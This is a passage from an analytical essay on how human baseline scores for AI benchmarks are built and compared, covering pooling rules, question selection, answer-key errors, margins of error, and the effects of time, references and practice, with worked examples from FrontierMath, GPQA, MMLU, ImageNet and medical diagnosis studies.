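| Chemist | 0.07 × 80% + 0.93 × 5% | 10% |
| Engineer | 0.04 × 80% + 0.96 × 5% | 8% |

When Humanity's Last Exam came out in early 2025, OpenAI's o1 scored 8%, and Phan and colleagues cited such results as evidence of a large gap between models and experts. Yet o1 did about as well as this imaginary engineer, who is already better than any real one is likely to be. The exam was also especially hard for o1 because the organizers rejected questions that o1 and several other models could answer, whereas GPQA's questions were chosen to be hard for outsiders.

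Models now score far higher than any of the three specialists in the table. The best result on Scale Labs' leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam* is 54.8%, and Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 has 46.1%. A mathematician who got every mathematics question right and guessed on the rest would get 44%. She could do better if she also knew a good deal of physics and computer science, which together make up 19% of the exam.

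These comparisons suggest that the leading models have much broader knowledge than any individual, but they don't show that a model beats the hummingbird specialist on hummingbirds. Nobody seems to have published that comparison for this exam. It would require a separate baseline for each subject, with enough people and questions in each to be reliable.

### Problems that cross specialties

Experts' work often requires knowledge from outside their specialties. An engineer who designs an artificial hip has to consider how metal wears, how bone grows around it and how the immune system reacts. If her specialty is metal and evaluators test her only on that, they will overstate how well she could handle the whole design alone. A model that knows something about all three has a real advantage over her, and a low human score on a broad test fairly reflects that advantage.

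However, engineers don't usually design artificial hips alone. They ask colleagues, so a test that forbids this measures something that rarely happens at work. The review of Humanity's Last Exam gives limited evidence of how much colleagues can contribute. In a check of biology, chemistry and health questions, the disagreement rate would have been 25% if one reviewer's objection had been enough to count a question. With several reviewers and a reply from the question's author, it was about 18%. In several cases, one reviewer knew something essential that the others had missed, such as a paper from decades earlier.

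Specialists also seem to be good at knowing when they need help. The baseliners in *SciPredict* rated how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. They were right about 5% of the time on the questions they rated least feasible and about 80% on those they rated most feasible. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of their own ratings, though they did better on questions people had rated predictable. A scientist who averages 20% but can tell which of her answers to trust is more useful than that average suggests, because she can take the other questions to someone else or run the experiment.

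Getting a colleague's help takes time, and the right person may be busy or hard to find. Searching the web isn't always a substitute, since GPQA's non-experts could do that and still scored only 34%. The engineer also has to realize that there is something to ask. If she has never heard that particles worn off an implant can cause inflammation, she won't think to call an immunologist. A benchmark can't measure this kind of gap, because whoever wrote the question has already noticed the problem.

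The breadth of knowledge a baseline should require depends on how people would do the work without the model. A family doctor in a remote village has to decide by herself whether a rash is dangerous, so her own score across all of medicine is the relevant one. In a large hospital, she could send a photograph to a dermatologist and get an answer the same day, so her own score on skin diseases would matter much less.

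## How many people's answers become one human score

The doctors in a large hospital together know more than any one of them. Evaluators who test several people therefore have to choose between reporting what a typical member of the group can do and what the group can do together. The group's score can be twice the typical member's, even when both are calculated from the same answers.

### Five ways to combine the same answers

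Suppose three people take a test and each solves 40% of the tasks. The evaluators can average the three scores or report only the best person's. They can also combine the results task by task. They might count a task as solved if a majority solved it or if anyone did, or they might use the score of the best attempt at that task.

The mean is 40%. We can calculate the other scores by assuming that each person's success on a task is independent of the others'. All three then solve a task with probability 0.4³ = 6.4%, and exactly two solve it with probability 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 28.8%. A majority therefore solves 35.2% of the tasks. All three fail with probability 0.6³ = 21.6%, so at least one person solves the other 78.4%.

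The best person's score depends on the length of the test. These three people are equally able, but on a test of 20 tasks one of them would probably be lucky, and the highest of the three scores would average about 49%. With 500 tasks it would average about 42%.

If answers are either right or wrong, taking the best attempt at each task gives the same 78% as counting the tasks that at least one person solved. The two rules differ when graders award points for quality. Suppose Anna gets 50 points on one task and 70 on another, Ben gets 60 on both, and Carla gets 70 and 50. Each of them averages 60, but the best attempts at the two tasks average 70.

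Voting lowers the score in the first example because each person is usually wrong. Three people who are each right 80% of the time would score about 90% by majority vote. The score also depends on how evaluators handle questions where nobody agrees. On open-ended questions, people who are wrong often give different wrong answers. If wrong answers never match and the evaluators break three-way ties at random, the three people who each know 40% of the answers will score about 50% by voting instead of 35%.

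All these figures assume independent errors, but people tend to fail on the same questions. Some questions are harder for everybody, and people with the same training often have the same gaps in their knowledge. The table shows the effect of these shared errors. In the middle column, each person has a 70% chance of answering correctly on half of the questions and a 10% chance on the other half, so the average is still 40%.

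| Rule | Independent, all tasks equally hard | Half the tasks easy, half hard | Everyone solves the same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Best person on 20 tasks | 49% | 47% | 40% |
| Majority | 35% | 41% | 40% |
| At least one person | 78% | 62% | 40% |

The rule for combining answers matters less when people make errors on the same questions, and more when they specialize. For example, three specialists who each solve 40% of a broad test, mostly in different fields, could together solve all of it, but a majority would be right on only 20% of the questions.

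Published human scores use several of these rules, and charts that reproduce the scores often omit which rule was used. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists a human score of 95.6% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a short text. That is the accuracy of a majority vote of five crowd-workers. Five people who were each right 82% of the time would reach the same score together if their errors were independent. Real errors overlap, so the individual workers were probably better than that, but a model could still beat most of them and fall short of the "human" score. The same list gives 77% for individuals and 98% for a panel on ARC-AGI-1, the first of the ARC Prize puzzle tests.

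Even a small difference between the average and the best person's scores can change whether a model appears to beat humans or only match them. *Careful design of Large Language Model pipelines enables expert-level retrieval* describes a test of 45 questions about evidence on nature conservation. The experts averaged 94.8% and the best of them got 97.8%, as did two models that could search the same evidence. Those models beat the average expert and tied with the best one, but the average and best experts differed by little more than one question, and the models' lead over the average was not statistically significant.

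A consensus can also include help that individuals didn't have. In *GPT-4o and OpenAI o1 Performance on the 2024 Spanish Competitive Medical Specialty*, two models from 2024 got at least 90% on the exam that Spanish doctors take to enter specialist training. They beat the average candidate and the top 10% of candidates, but a consensus of exam instructors scored higher than both models. The instructors could use textbooks and AI tools, though they reported using them very little.

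### The expert score on MMLU

MMLU is a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Its 89.8% figure for expert performance is an estimate, not a score that any person or group achieved. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) produced it for *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* without testing any experts.

"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", the paper that introduced MMLU, estimates expert accuracy from scores on real exams. Many of MMLU's medical questions, for example, come from practice material for the US Medical Licensing Examination, on which a candidate at the 95th percentile gets about 87%. The paper combines this figure with the equivalent figures for the other exams, using "an educated guess" where none could be found.

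Someone who matched this estimate in every subject would have to be among the top 5% of candidates in medicine, law, psychology and many other fields. If results on different exams were independent, only one person in 400 would be in the top 5% on two of them, and one in 8,000 on three. People who do well on one exam tend to do well on others, so the true shares are higher, but hardly anyone has studied more than a few of these subjects at a professional level. The 89.8% therefore describes a hypothetical group with a different top candidate for each subject.

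The members of this committee have also forgotten very little, since people usually study for months before a licensing exam. Judging by the Dutch doctors, experienced doctors would probably score well below 87% on MMLU's medical questions without preparing.

Hendrycks and colleagues did test one group, crowd-workers with no particular specialty, who scored 34.5%. Correcting for guessing among four options reduces this to 13%. Leading models passed 90% some time ago, which puts them above both the crowd-workers and the combined expert estimate. For a comparison with real doctors, the 87% on medical questions is more useful than the combined estimate, because it at least comes from people who took a medical exam.

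### Eight teams and 23 problems

FrontierMath is a set of 300 mathematics problems that range from advanced undergraduate work to research. *FrontierMath competition* describes how Epoch AI, the research organization that made the set, invited mathematicians to provide a human baseline in March 2025. About 40 people took part, in eight teams of four or five. Roughly half were exceptional undergraduates, and the rest had a graduate degree or were working towards one. Each team had four and a half hours for 23 problems and could use the internet and write code, but not ask AI for help.

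According to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, individual teams solved between 13% and 26% of the 23 problems, with an average of 19%. Together, the teams solved 8 problems (35%), counting each problem that at least one team solved. OpenAI's o4-mini, a small model from 2025, solved 5 (22%), which is more than the average team but fewer than all the teams together.

The contest shows how much people's failures overlap. If each team had solved 19% of the problems independently and all the problems had been equally hard, at least one team would have solved 1 − 0.81⁸ = 81% of them. In fact, the teams together solved only 8 of the 23 problems, less than half of that percentage. An average of 19% means the eight teams gave about 35 correct answers in total, so more than half of the teams typically solved each of those 8 problems.

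Epoch AI considers 35% too high a baseline because it counts eight attempts at each problem for people and only one for the model. But 19% is probably too low, because the harder problems came from four areas of mathematics and no team had an expert in each. The organizers estimate that a team with all four experts would probably score 20% to 30%.

Evaluators can pool models' results in the same way. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* found that 57% of the problems had been solved by at least one model on at least one run. Repeated runs of GPT-5, then a leading model, seemed to level off below 50%. The 57% covers the whole benchmark, not just the contest problems, so it isn't directly comparable with the teams' 35%. But pooling raises scores for models too, so evaluators should compare a pooled human score with a pooled model score.

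The choice of problems matters as much as the rule for combining answers. The organizers favoured problems that needed little background or matched the participants' fields, which made the test easier for them. But 70% of the problems were research-level, compared with 40% in the full benchmark, which made the test harder for everyone. When the organizers reweighted the results to match the full benchmark, the average team's score rose from 19% to about 30%, and the pooled score rose from 35% to 52%.

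They were right to distrust this adjustment, because the same reweighting predicts that o4-mini would get about 37% on the full benchmark, and it actually got 19%. The easier problems in the contest were probably easier than other problems with the same difficulty label. If the adjustment exaggerated the human scores by the same factor, the average team would get about 15% on the full benchmark and all the teams together about 27%.

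### Keeping the questions that experts got right

GPQA Diamond shows a less obvious effect of choosing questions. Experts answered the full GPQA set, two to each question, and got 65% right. On the 198 Diamond questions, the same experts got 81%. OpenAI later recruited other people with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions, and they got only about 70%.

*Mapping IQ, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA, HLE* explains that a question could enter the Diamond set only if both experts agreed on its answer. This is a sensible way to remove questions with wrong or disputed answers, but it also removes many sound questions on which an expert slipped and keeps questions on which both experts were lucky. The experts' score on the remaining questions is too high because the evaluators used the experts' own results to select them, a problem statisticians call selection on the outcome.

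An invented example separates the two effects. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions. Experts have a 90% chance on half of them and a 40% chance on the other half, for an average of 65%. Two experts answer every question, and the evaluators keep those that both got right:

| | Questions at first | Both experts right | New expert's chance on each | New expert's correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
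| Easier half | 500 | 405 | 90% | 364.5 |
| Harder half | 500 | 80 | 40% | 32 |
| Total | 1,000 | 485 | | 396.5, or 82% |

The original experts score 100% on the 485 questions because the questions were selected for their correct answers. A new expert scores 82% on them, up from 65% before selection, because the selected questions are easier for experts in general. The remaining 18 points of the original experts' score come from luck that a new expert won't repeat.

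GPQA's original experts scored 81% on the Diamond set, so the selection can't have required every expert to answer correctly. Experts who got a question wrong but then accepted the official answer probably counted as agreeing with it. After each expert had answered, the organizers showed them the official answer and asked whether it was uncontroversially correct. On the full set, the first experts said yes 80% of the time and the second experts 85%, although they had answered only 65% of the questions correctly.

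The rule for non-experts had the opposite effect. GPQA kept only questions that most of them had missed, which helps explain why they scored 21.9% on the Diamond set, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

Selection probably doesn't account for the whole difference between 81% and 70%. OpenAI's experts may have been less closely matched to the questions, or may not have tried as hard. But 70% is the fairer baseline for a model, because neither OpenAI's experts nor the model influenced which questions stayed in the set. In 2024, the choice of baseline determined whether o1 could be said to beat the experts. HumanProgress' *In awe* quotes a press report that o1 scored 78% on the Diamond set, which is 8 points above OpenAI's experts and 3 points below the original ones.

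### When experts' opinions are the answer key

Some questions have no fact to check, so evaluators use the experts' own judgments as the answer key. A human score on such a test measures how often experts agree with one another. For example, the 79.6% score that the Policy Lab's list gives for a "committee of domain experts" on a finance benchmark is a rate of agreement.

Experts often disagree with one another. In *Assessing multiple-choice question quality in internal medicine*, three experts classified 85 exam questions by the kind of thinking each required. All three agreed on 11 questions, two agreed on 57, and all three differed on 17. The researchers then used the experts' consensus as the standard for judging AI models.

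An expert who helped make the answer key has an advantage over a model that didn't. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Sentiment Analysis in Pregnancy-Related Weight Discussions*, two experts labelled the sentiment of 210 Reddit posts and agreed on 59% of them. After adjudication, 200 posts had a consensus label, which one expert had matched 76.5% of the time and the other 82.5%. The model Gemini 3 Flash matched it on 98 of 150 test posts, or 65%. That is lower than either expert's score, but slightly higher than the rate at which the experts had agreed with each other. More than half of the model's errors were on posts that had divided the experts.

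*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) avoided this problem in testing whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. *TASTE* used one pair's preferences as the answer key and measured how well the other pair agreed with it, so no researcher was compared with herself or her discussion partner.

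Before the discussions, agreement was 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. It rose to 68% for revised preferences that researchers held with strong confidence, and to 77% when the two proposals' scores also differed by at least two points. The final benchmark has 92 such comparisons. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60%.

With two options, correcting for guessing lowers the model's score from 60% to 20% and the human score from 77% to 54%, so the model is further behind than it looks from the raw scores. The human estimate is also conservative, because the model saw both proposals side by side, whereas the 77% comes from picking a random researcher's score for each proposal, often from two different people. When the same researcher had scored both proposals, which was the case for only 50 of the 92 comparisons, agreement was 83%. The model's raw score of 60% has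 a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the model may have done no better than chance.

The 77% applies only to comparisons that people found clear. If Baig and colleagues had kept the close calls, human agreement would have been lower, and the model might have looked nearly as good as the researchers. A commenter on *TASTE* estimated that researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. Longer study might change some of their preferences.

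A model that exceeded 77% wouldn't necessarily have better judgment than the researchers. Suppose that in every comparison, 80% of researchers prefer one proposal and 20% the other. Two randomly chosen researchers will agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. A model that always picks the more popular proposal will agree with a random researcher 80% of the time, which is 12 points above the human score. If most researchers prefer the worse proposal, a model that picks the better one will lower its score. To show that a model's taste in research is better than people's, someone would have to carry out the proposals and see which ones work.

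### Errors in the answer key

Answer keys for factual questions can also contain errors. If 15% of the official answers are wrong, a person who knows everything will score about 85%, because she will rarely match the key where it is wrong. Someone who knows 90% of the true answers will score about 77% (0.85 × 90%).

Humanity's Last Exam has had the most public dispute of this kind. FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for scientific research, checked the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions with an AI agent and outside experts, and estimated that published research directly conflicts with about 29% of the official answers. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) breaks down the answers to the 321 questions as roughly 30% contradicted, 50% supported and 20% open to interpretation. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer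 was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that chemists have only ever made a few atoms of this element, and that it is probably neither a gas nor very inert.

Ríos traces the errors to how the exam's makers selected questions, another case of selection on the outcome. They accepted only questions that the leading models of 2024 got wrong, but a model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong key, and models can solve 80% of the other 950. The filter lets through 190 sound questions and practically all 50 bad ones, so the share with a wrong key rises from 5% to 21%. Human reviewers looked at the questions afterwards, but the makers didn't expect them to verify every solution in full.

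*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* responds to critics by citing the 18% disagreement rate from the exam makers' own review of biology, chemistry and health questions. It argues that some answers come from contributors' hands-on experiments and don't appear in the literature, and that some critics looked for a source that proved an answer when the question only asked for the most plausible of several options. It also announces a version of the exam that the makers will keep correcting.

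The argument about unpublished experiments is reasonable when the published literature doesn't address the question. It is less convincing when published papers contradict the key, which is what FutureHouse counted. Nobody outside the contributor's laboratory can check an unpublished result. Even if the makers' 18% is the better estimate, a chemist who answered every question correctly would lose nearly a fifth of the points on these questions.

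In a larger check, *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Alibaba went through all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions could concern the wording of a question or the explanation of its answer, so 1,143 isn't a count of wrong answers. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the corrected exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong. Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as one source of evidence when deciding what to correct, which could have shifted some answers towards what models tend to say, though experts made the final decisions.

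A model's answers sometimes reveal mistakes in the answer key. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in many areas of theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less. With web search, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50. Its score was lower at first because several more of its answers differed from the key. The specialists who had supplied those problems then found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the model's answer was correct in each case.

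This gives a rough idea of how accurate specialists are on problems they chose and had already solved, although Chandra and colleagues did not test any people. If there were five such errors, the specialists were right on about 90% of the 50 problems. Some had used AI tools while preparing their solutions. Assuming a human baseline of 100% because experts wrote the answers would therefore have been wrong.

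The correction also shows a risk of using a fixed answer key when models are as good as the people who wrote it. If the evaluators hadn't rechecked the key, they would have counted the experts' errors as the model's. Checking only the answers on which the model and key disagree creates a bias in the model's favor, because it can raise the model's score but hardly ever lower it. That bias should be small here, since the answers were long numbers and a model was unlikely to make exactly the same error as an expert.

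### How uncertain a small group's score is

A different group of people would have scored differently, and so would the same group on different questions. An honest margin of error has to allow for both. A reasonable approximation for the standard error of a group's average is:

standard error = √(*s*<sub>people</sub>² / *n* + *s*<sub>questions</sub>² / *m*)

Here *n* is the number of people and *m* is the number of questions. *s*<sub>people</sub> is the standard deviation of people's scores, and *s*<sub>questions</sub> is the standard deviation, across questions, of the share of people who got each one right. The formula slightly overstates the uncertainty because it counts some noise twice. The true average for similar people and similar questions will usually lie within about two standard errors of the measured average.

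The FrontierMath contest is an example, with teams in place of people. The eight teams scored between 13% and 26%, which suggests a standard deviation of about 5 points. Dividing by √8 gives a standard error of about 1.8 points for the average team score.

The problems varied far more. Fifteen had a success rate of zero, and the other eight averaged 55%. Even if those eight were all equally hard, the standard deviation across the 23 problems would be 27 points, and dividing by √23 gives a standard error of 5.6 points. The combined standard error is √(1.8² + 5.6²) = 5.9 points, so the 95% interval around the average team's 19% runs from about 7% to 31%.

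The eight teams attempted the same 23 problems, so their 184 results are not independent. Treating them as independent, a common mistake, would give a margin of error of only 6 points either way, half the proper one. Doubling the number of teams would still leave a margin of more than 11 points, whereas doubling the number of problems would reduce it to about 9.

The formula for the interval also requires problems and participants drawn at random from some larger population. The organizers instead chose problems to suit the participants, most of whom lived around Boston, and the formula can't correct for that.

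If people and a model answer the same questions, the comparison between them is more precise than this interval suggests, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores. Evaluators should then calculate the difference between the model's score and the group's on each question, and base the margin of error on how much those differences vary. In the contest, o4-mini solved 5 problems and the teams solved about 4.4 on average. We can't tell from this which was better, because the lead was less than one problem and the model was run only once.

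## How time, tools and preparation change human scores

The same people can get very different scores on the same questions, depending on how the evaluators run the test. For *HumanVQA*, researchers at the California Institute of Technology tested 153 people on 960 questions about images from ten existing benchmarks. They showed the image either for 80 milliseconds, usually too short for the eyes to move, or until the participant moved on. They also varied whether people read the question before seeing the image.

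In the main online experiment, 100 people chose between two answers to each question, so guessing alone would give 50%:

| Condition | Image visible for | Question first shown | Accuracy | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 80 ms | After the image | 66.9% | 34% |
| Cued glimpse | 80 ms | Before the image | 68.7% | 37% |
| Free viewing | As long as wanted | After the image | 75.8% | 52% |
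| Guided search | As long as wanted | Before the image | 81.0% | 62% |

The best raw score was 14 points above the worst, and after correction the best score was almost twice the worst. On one of the ten benchmarks, the raw gap between best and worst was 24 points. Knowing the question in advance added 5 points when people had time to look for the answer, but only 2 when they didn't.

The researchers gave the same questions to 20 models. Thirteen beat the people who had only a glimpse of the images, and six of those also beat the people in guided search. Whether the other seven count as better than humans depends on how the humans saw the images. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 93.5% and outscored people in every condition.

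Flashing pictures for 80 milliseconds would be an unusual way to set a human baseline, but free viewing and guided search are both reasonable, and their scores still differ by 5 points. Readers usually can't tell which method produced a published score. Of the 101 benchmark reports the researchers audited, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of people tested. Only one report stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution.

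The report that gave the resolution introduced V*, a benchmark of questions about small details in large images. Its published human score is 98.95%, while people in guided search got 60.6% on a sample of its questions. They couldn't zoom in, and some of the details may have been too small to see on their screens. The comparison is rough because the published score covers the whole benchmark in its original format, but it suggests that much of the human error on such questions comes from the display.

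Scores were also lower with more answer options, mostly because guesses were less likely to be right. When 33 other people answered 192 of the questions with the original two to five options, accuracy in guided search was 57.8%, compared with 73.6% for the same questions with two options. After correction for guessing, the scores were about 44% and 47% in guided search, and 35% and 34% in free viewing.

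The researchers recommend guided search as the standard, because models also receive the question and the image together. They would let people zoom when details matter. They also asked models to predict what a person would answer after a glimpse, but this brought the models' answers no closer to those of people who had glimpsed the image, so for now evaluators still have to test people.

### Closed book and open book

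On tests of expert knowledge, the most important condition is probably whether people can look things up. A closed-book test measures what they remember that day. An open-book test also measures what they can find, understand and apply in the time allowed, so forgetting matters much less.

We can divide the questions on a test into a share *k* that someone can answer from memory, a share *f* whose answers she has forgotten, and a share *n* that she never learned to answer. If references let her recover a fraction *r* of what she forgot and work out a fraction *u* of what she never learned, then:

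closed-book score = *k*

open-book score = *k* + *r* × *f* + *u* × *n*

Suppose two engineers once learned 70% of the material on a test. The first remembers all of it, and the second has forgotten 30 of those 70 points. Their closed-book scores are 70% and 40%. With references and plenty of time, each might recover 80% of what she forgot and work out 20% of what she never learned. The first engineer then scores 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 76%, and the second scores 40% + 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%. The references and extra time reduce the gap caused by forgetting from 30 points to 6.

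A tight time limit restores most of the effect. If the engineers have time to recover only a fifth of what they forgot, and no time to learn anything new, they score 70% and 46%.

These fractions are invented, but *r* should usually be much larger than *u*. Doctors in the refresher studies relearned anatomy within hours, whereas GPQA's non-experts did badly even with a search engine. Letting people use references therefore helps an out-of-practice expert a lot, and an outsider much less.

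### Doctors without references

A weakness of open-book tests is that the answers may be online. Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) faced this problem in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, which tested doctors and AI systems on 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A doctor or model starts with two or three sentences about a patient, asks questions, orders tests and commits to one diagnosis. A language model with access to the case file supplies the findings, and another judges the diagnosis.

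The researchers recruited 21 doctors in the US and UK with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. The doctors had no time limit and could order as many tests as they liked, but the researchers told them not to use search engines, language models or other online medical sources. Otherwise they might have found the published cases or read an AI-generated summary above their search results.

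The doctors averaged 19.9% on the 56 most recent cases, and the best of them scored 41%. OpenAI's o3 scored 78.6% on the full set. Microsoft's system, which has a model play a panel of five doctors, scored between 79.9% and 85.5% with o3, depending on its budget for tests. The difference in cases doesn't explain the gap, since the AI systems tended to do better on the 56 recent cases than on the full set.

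Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* announced a success rate more than four times that of "a group of experienced physicians". Fortune (2025) quoted the company as saying that its system's reasoning abilities "exceed those of any individual physician" in many respects. A year later, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) charted the result as AI crossing the "expert baseline", and mentioned only in a note that the doctors were generalists working without search.

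Clinicians objected to the comparison. In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) point out that the study tested only 21 doctors, that they couldn't consult textbooks or colleagues, and that the journal picks unusual cases. The small sample is the least serious of these problems, because even the best doctor was far behind the system. The choice of cases matters more because none of the patients was healthy, so the study couldn't show how often the system would diagnose a disease that wasn't there.

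*Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023), an earlier Google study, gives some idea of how much references would have helped. In it, 20 clinicians read 302 cases from the same journal and listed possible diagnoses, first without help and then with it. Their unaided lists of up to ten diagnoses included the right one 33.6% of the time. Clinicians who then used search engines and standard medical references reached 44.4%, and those who also had Google's model reached 51.7%. The model alone reached 59.1%.

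Microsoft's doctors would have scored about 31% if references had raised their score by the same 11 points, or about 26% if references had raised it by the same proportion. The tasks were different, since Google's clinicians saw the whole case at once and could list several diagnoses, but the closed-book rule probably explains only a small part of Microsoft's 60-point gap.

The doctors' lack of specialization may explain more. A family doctor who suspects a rare cancer would refer the patient to an oncologist, but the study counted only what she could diagnose herself. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this, and ask whether AI should be compared with individual doctors or with a hospital's whole team. Their results support the claim that the system beats unaided generalists on very hard cases, but not the broader claim about "any individual physician", because no specialist took the test.

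In some evaluations, only the model can use references. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis in Rare Diseases* (2025) compares nine clinicians with an AI system on 110 cases of rare disease. Both received the same patient records, but the clinicians had no references or tools, while the AI system included a component that retrieves information from a medical knowledge base.

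Evaluators can test people under several conditions instead of choosing one. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) gave 101 American generalist doctors six cases each, based on real requests for a specialist's advice. Each doctor handled two cases with conventional resources but no AI, two with a leading AI model available, and two with any resource, including AI. Doctors did better in both conditions that allowed AI than with conventional resources alone. Even with the model's help, they scored below leading models working alone, partly because they left out good recommendations the model had given them.

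### Paying experts to study first

References help less when someone has to search for the right idea during the test. *TasteVal* therefore paid its 24 experts to read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand and write a short literature review. The experts already had research experience related to their tasks. They knew only roughly what problem they would face, so they could refresh their knowledge but not work out a solution in advance.

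The benchmark has eight tasks in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. The person or model taking the test decides which experiments to run, and an AI coding agent carries them out, so programming skill matters little. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor. People could search the internet, but the organizers didn't let them use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

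The main score is a compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs / computing time the model needs

The multiplier is the time the expert took to reach a result divided by the time the model needs to reach the same result. A model that needs 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 has a multiplier of 2. The comparison favours the humans because the expert baseline for each task was the best human attempt, while each model's score was an average over six attempts.

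Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 still led with a multiplier of 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). GPT-6 Astra had 1.60, but its interval goes down to 0.77, so it may have been no better than the experts. Opus 5.5's lead was much smaller in the quality of the final result, where its improvement over a simple starting solution was 14% larger than the best expert's. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

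Because the experts had just studied the field, forgetting is a less convincing explanation for their loss than it would be for Microsoft's doctors. The reading also let them catch up on recent work they might have missed. Nobody tested similar experts without the preparation, so we don't know how much it affected their scores. It was fairly cheap, since 4 to 16 hours of reading at the experts' average pay of $119 an hour comes to about $480 to $1,900.

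People who have read about a field still have to learn how an unfamiliar test works. A monitoring program rejected experiment descriptions that were too vague or that told the coding agent how to write its code. It rejected 5.6 per human attempt and 0.5 per Opus 5.5 attempt, and three-quarters of the human rejections were for vagueness. The experts learned quickly, and their rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten hours of computing than in the first ten. Rejected descriptions used no computing time, so these mistakes probably had little direct effect on the multiplier, but they took up the experts' working hours.

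### Practice with the test itself

ImageNet, a collection of photographs that drove much of the progress in computer vision in the 2010s, shows how much such practice can matter. The task is to assign each photograph to one of 1,000 categories, including 118 breeds of dog. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports the best-known human score, which comes from one person. He practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 others. With five guesses per image, he missed 5.1%.

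A second person practised on only 100 images and missed 12.0% of 258. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* reports an informal trial in which five people got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81% (19% missed). These people saw different images and may have differed in ability, so practice may not account for the whole range.

Andrej Karpathy's labelling page, where visitors can try the test, lists an error rate of 6.7% for GoogLeNet, Google's model at the time. GoogLeNet therefore did worse than the person with the most practice, but better than the other person and all five people in the informal trial. In early 2015, researchers began to claim that newer models had surpassed humans on ImageNet.

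Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) tested that claim in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, using five people with far more training. All five had co-written the study, because it was hard to persuade anyone else to learn 1,000 categories and label thousands of images. They practised on 3,000 images, with exercises that gave immediate feedback on difficult groups such as terriers and monkeys. They also wrote a guide to 431 of the categories. During the test they could consult the guide and 100 example images for each category.

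Three of the five participants had already seen the test images while preparing a better answer key, which accepted more than one label where several were correct. They then avoided the images for six months to forget the labels. The other two had never seen the images, and both still beat the best model, so memory of the answers can't explain the result.

The five people scored between 91.9% and 97.3% on the original images, where the best model of 2020 scored 95.5%. On a newer set collected in the same way, they scored between 91.1% and 96.7%, and the model scored 89.6%. Shankar and colleagues calculate that all five outscored the models of early 2015 by 3 to 9 points. The first claims that models were more accurate than humans were therefore true only for people with less practice.

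Some gaps in knowledge remained after this training. All five people missed the same ten images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. The best person got more than 99% right on inanimate objects.

Models have since caught up on this test as well. According to *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), the best models scored over 97% under the more generous answer key, and nearly half of their answers still marked wrong turned out to be correct.

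### Giving people and models the same chance

Practice also makes the comparison fairer, because the models had learned the categories from more than a million labelled images. Someone who recognizes an elephant still can't choose "tusker" if she doesn't know it is an ImageNet category. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argues more generally that a poor score may reflect the conditions of the test and not a lack of ability. Researchers should therefore put people and machines under similar constraints before concluding that one lacks an ability the other has. For example, a person sees sharply only at the centre of her gaze, while a model may receive every part of an image in equal detail.

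Unequal conditions can also put the model at a disadvantage. Researchers had found that people handled certain complicated sentences better than language models did, but only the people had received instructions and training. In *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2024), Andrew Lampinen of Google DeepMind added a few examples to the models' prompts, and larger models then did better than the people had.

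Wu and colleagues compared doctors and models under the same kind of instructions, because instructions that encouraged complete recommendations had improved the scores of general-purpose models. Without such instructions, a doctor who wrote only the most important step might have lost points for omitting things she considered obvious.

People and language models cannot have equal preparation, because nobody can read as much as a model has processed in training. Equal preparation may not be desirable either. An employer wants to know how people perform with their usual tools and habits, while a psychologist comparing abilities wants to remove differences in both. But evaluators can reasonably give people and models the same information about the task, including what counts as a good answer and how the scoring works.

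### Pay and effort

People may not use the time and tools they are given, so human scores collected with no time limit per image can reflect very different amounts of effort. In *HumanVQA*, participants who could look at an image for as long as they wanted typically looked for about two seconds. They earned $14 an hour and had 140 minutes to answer 240 questions. The ImageNet labellers, who were testing themselves for their own study, spent up to 40 minutes on a single image.

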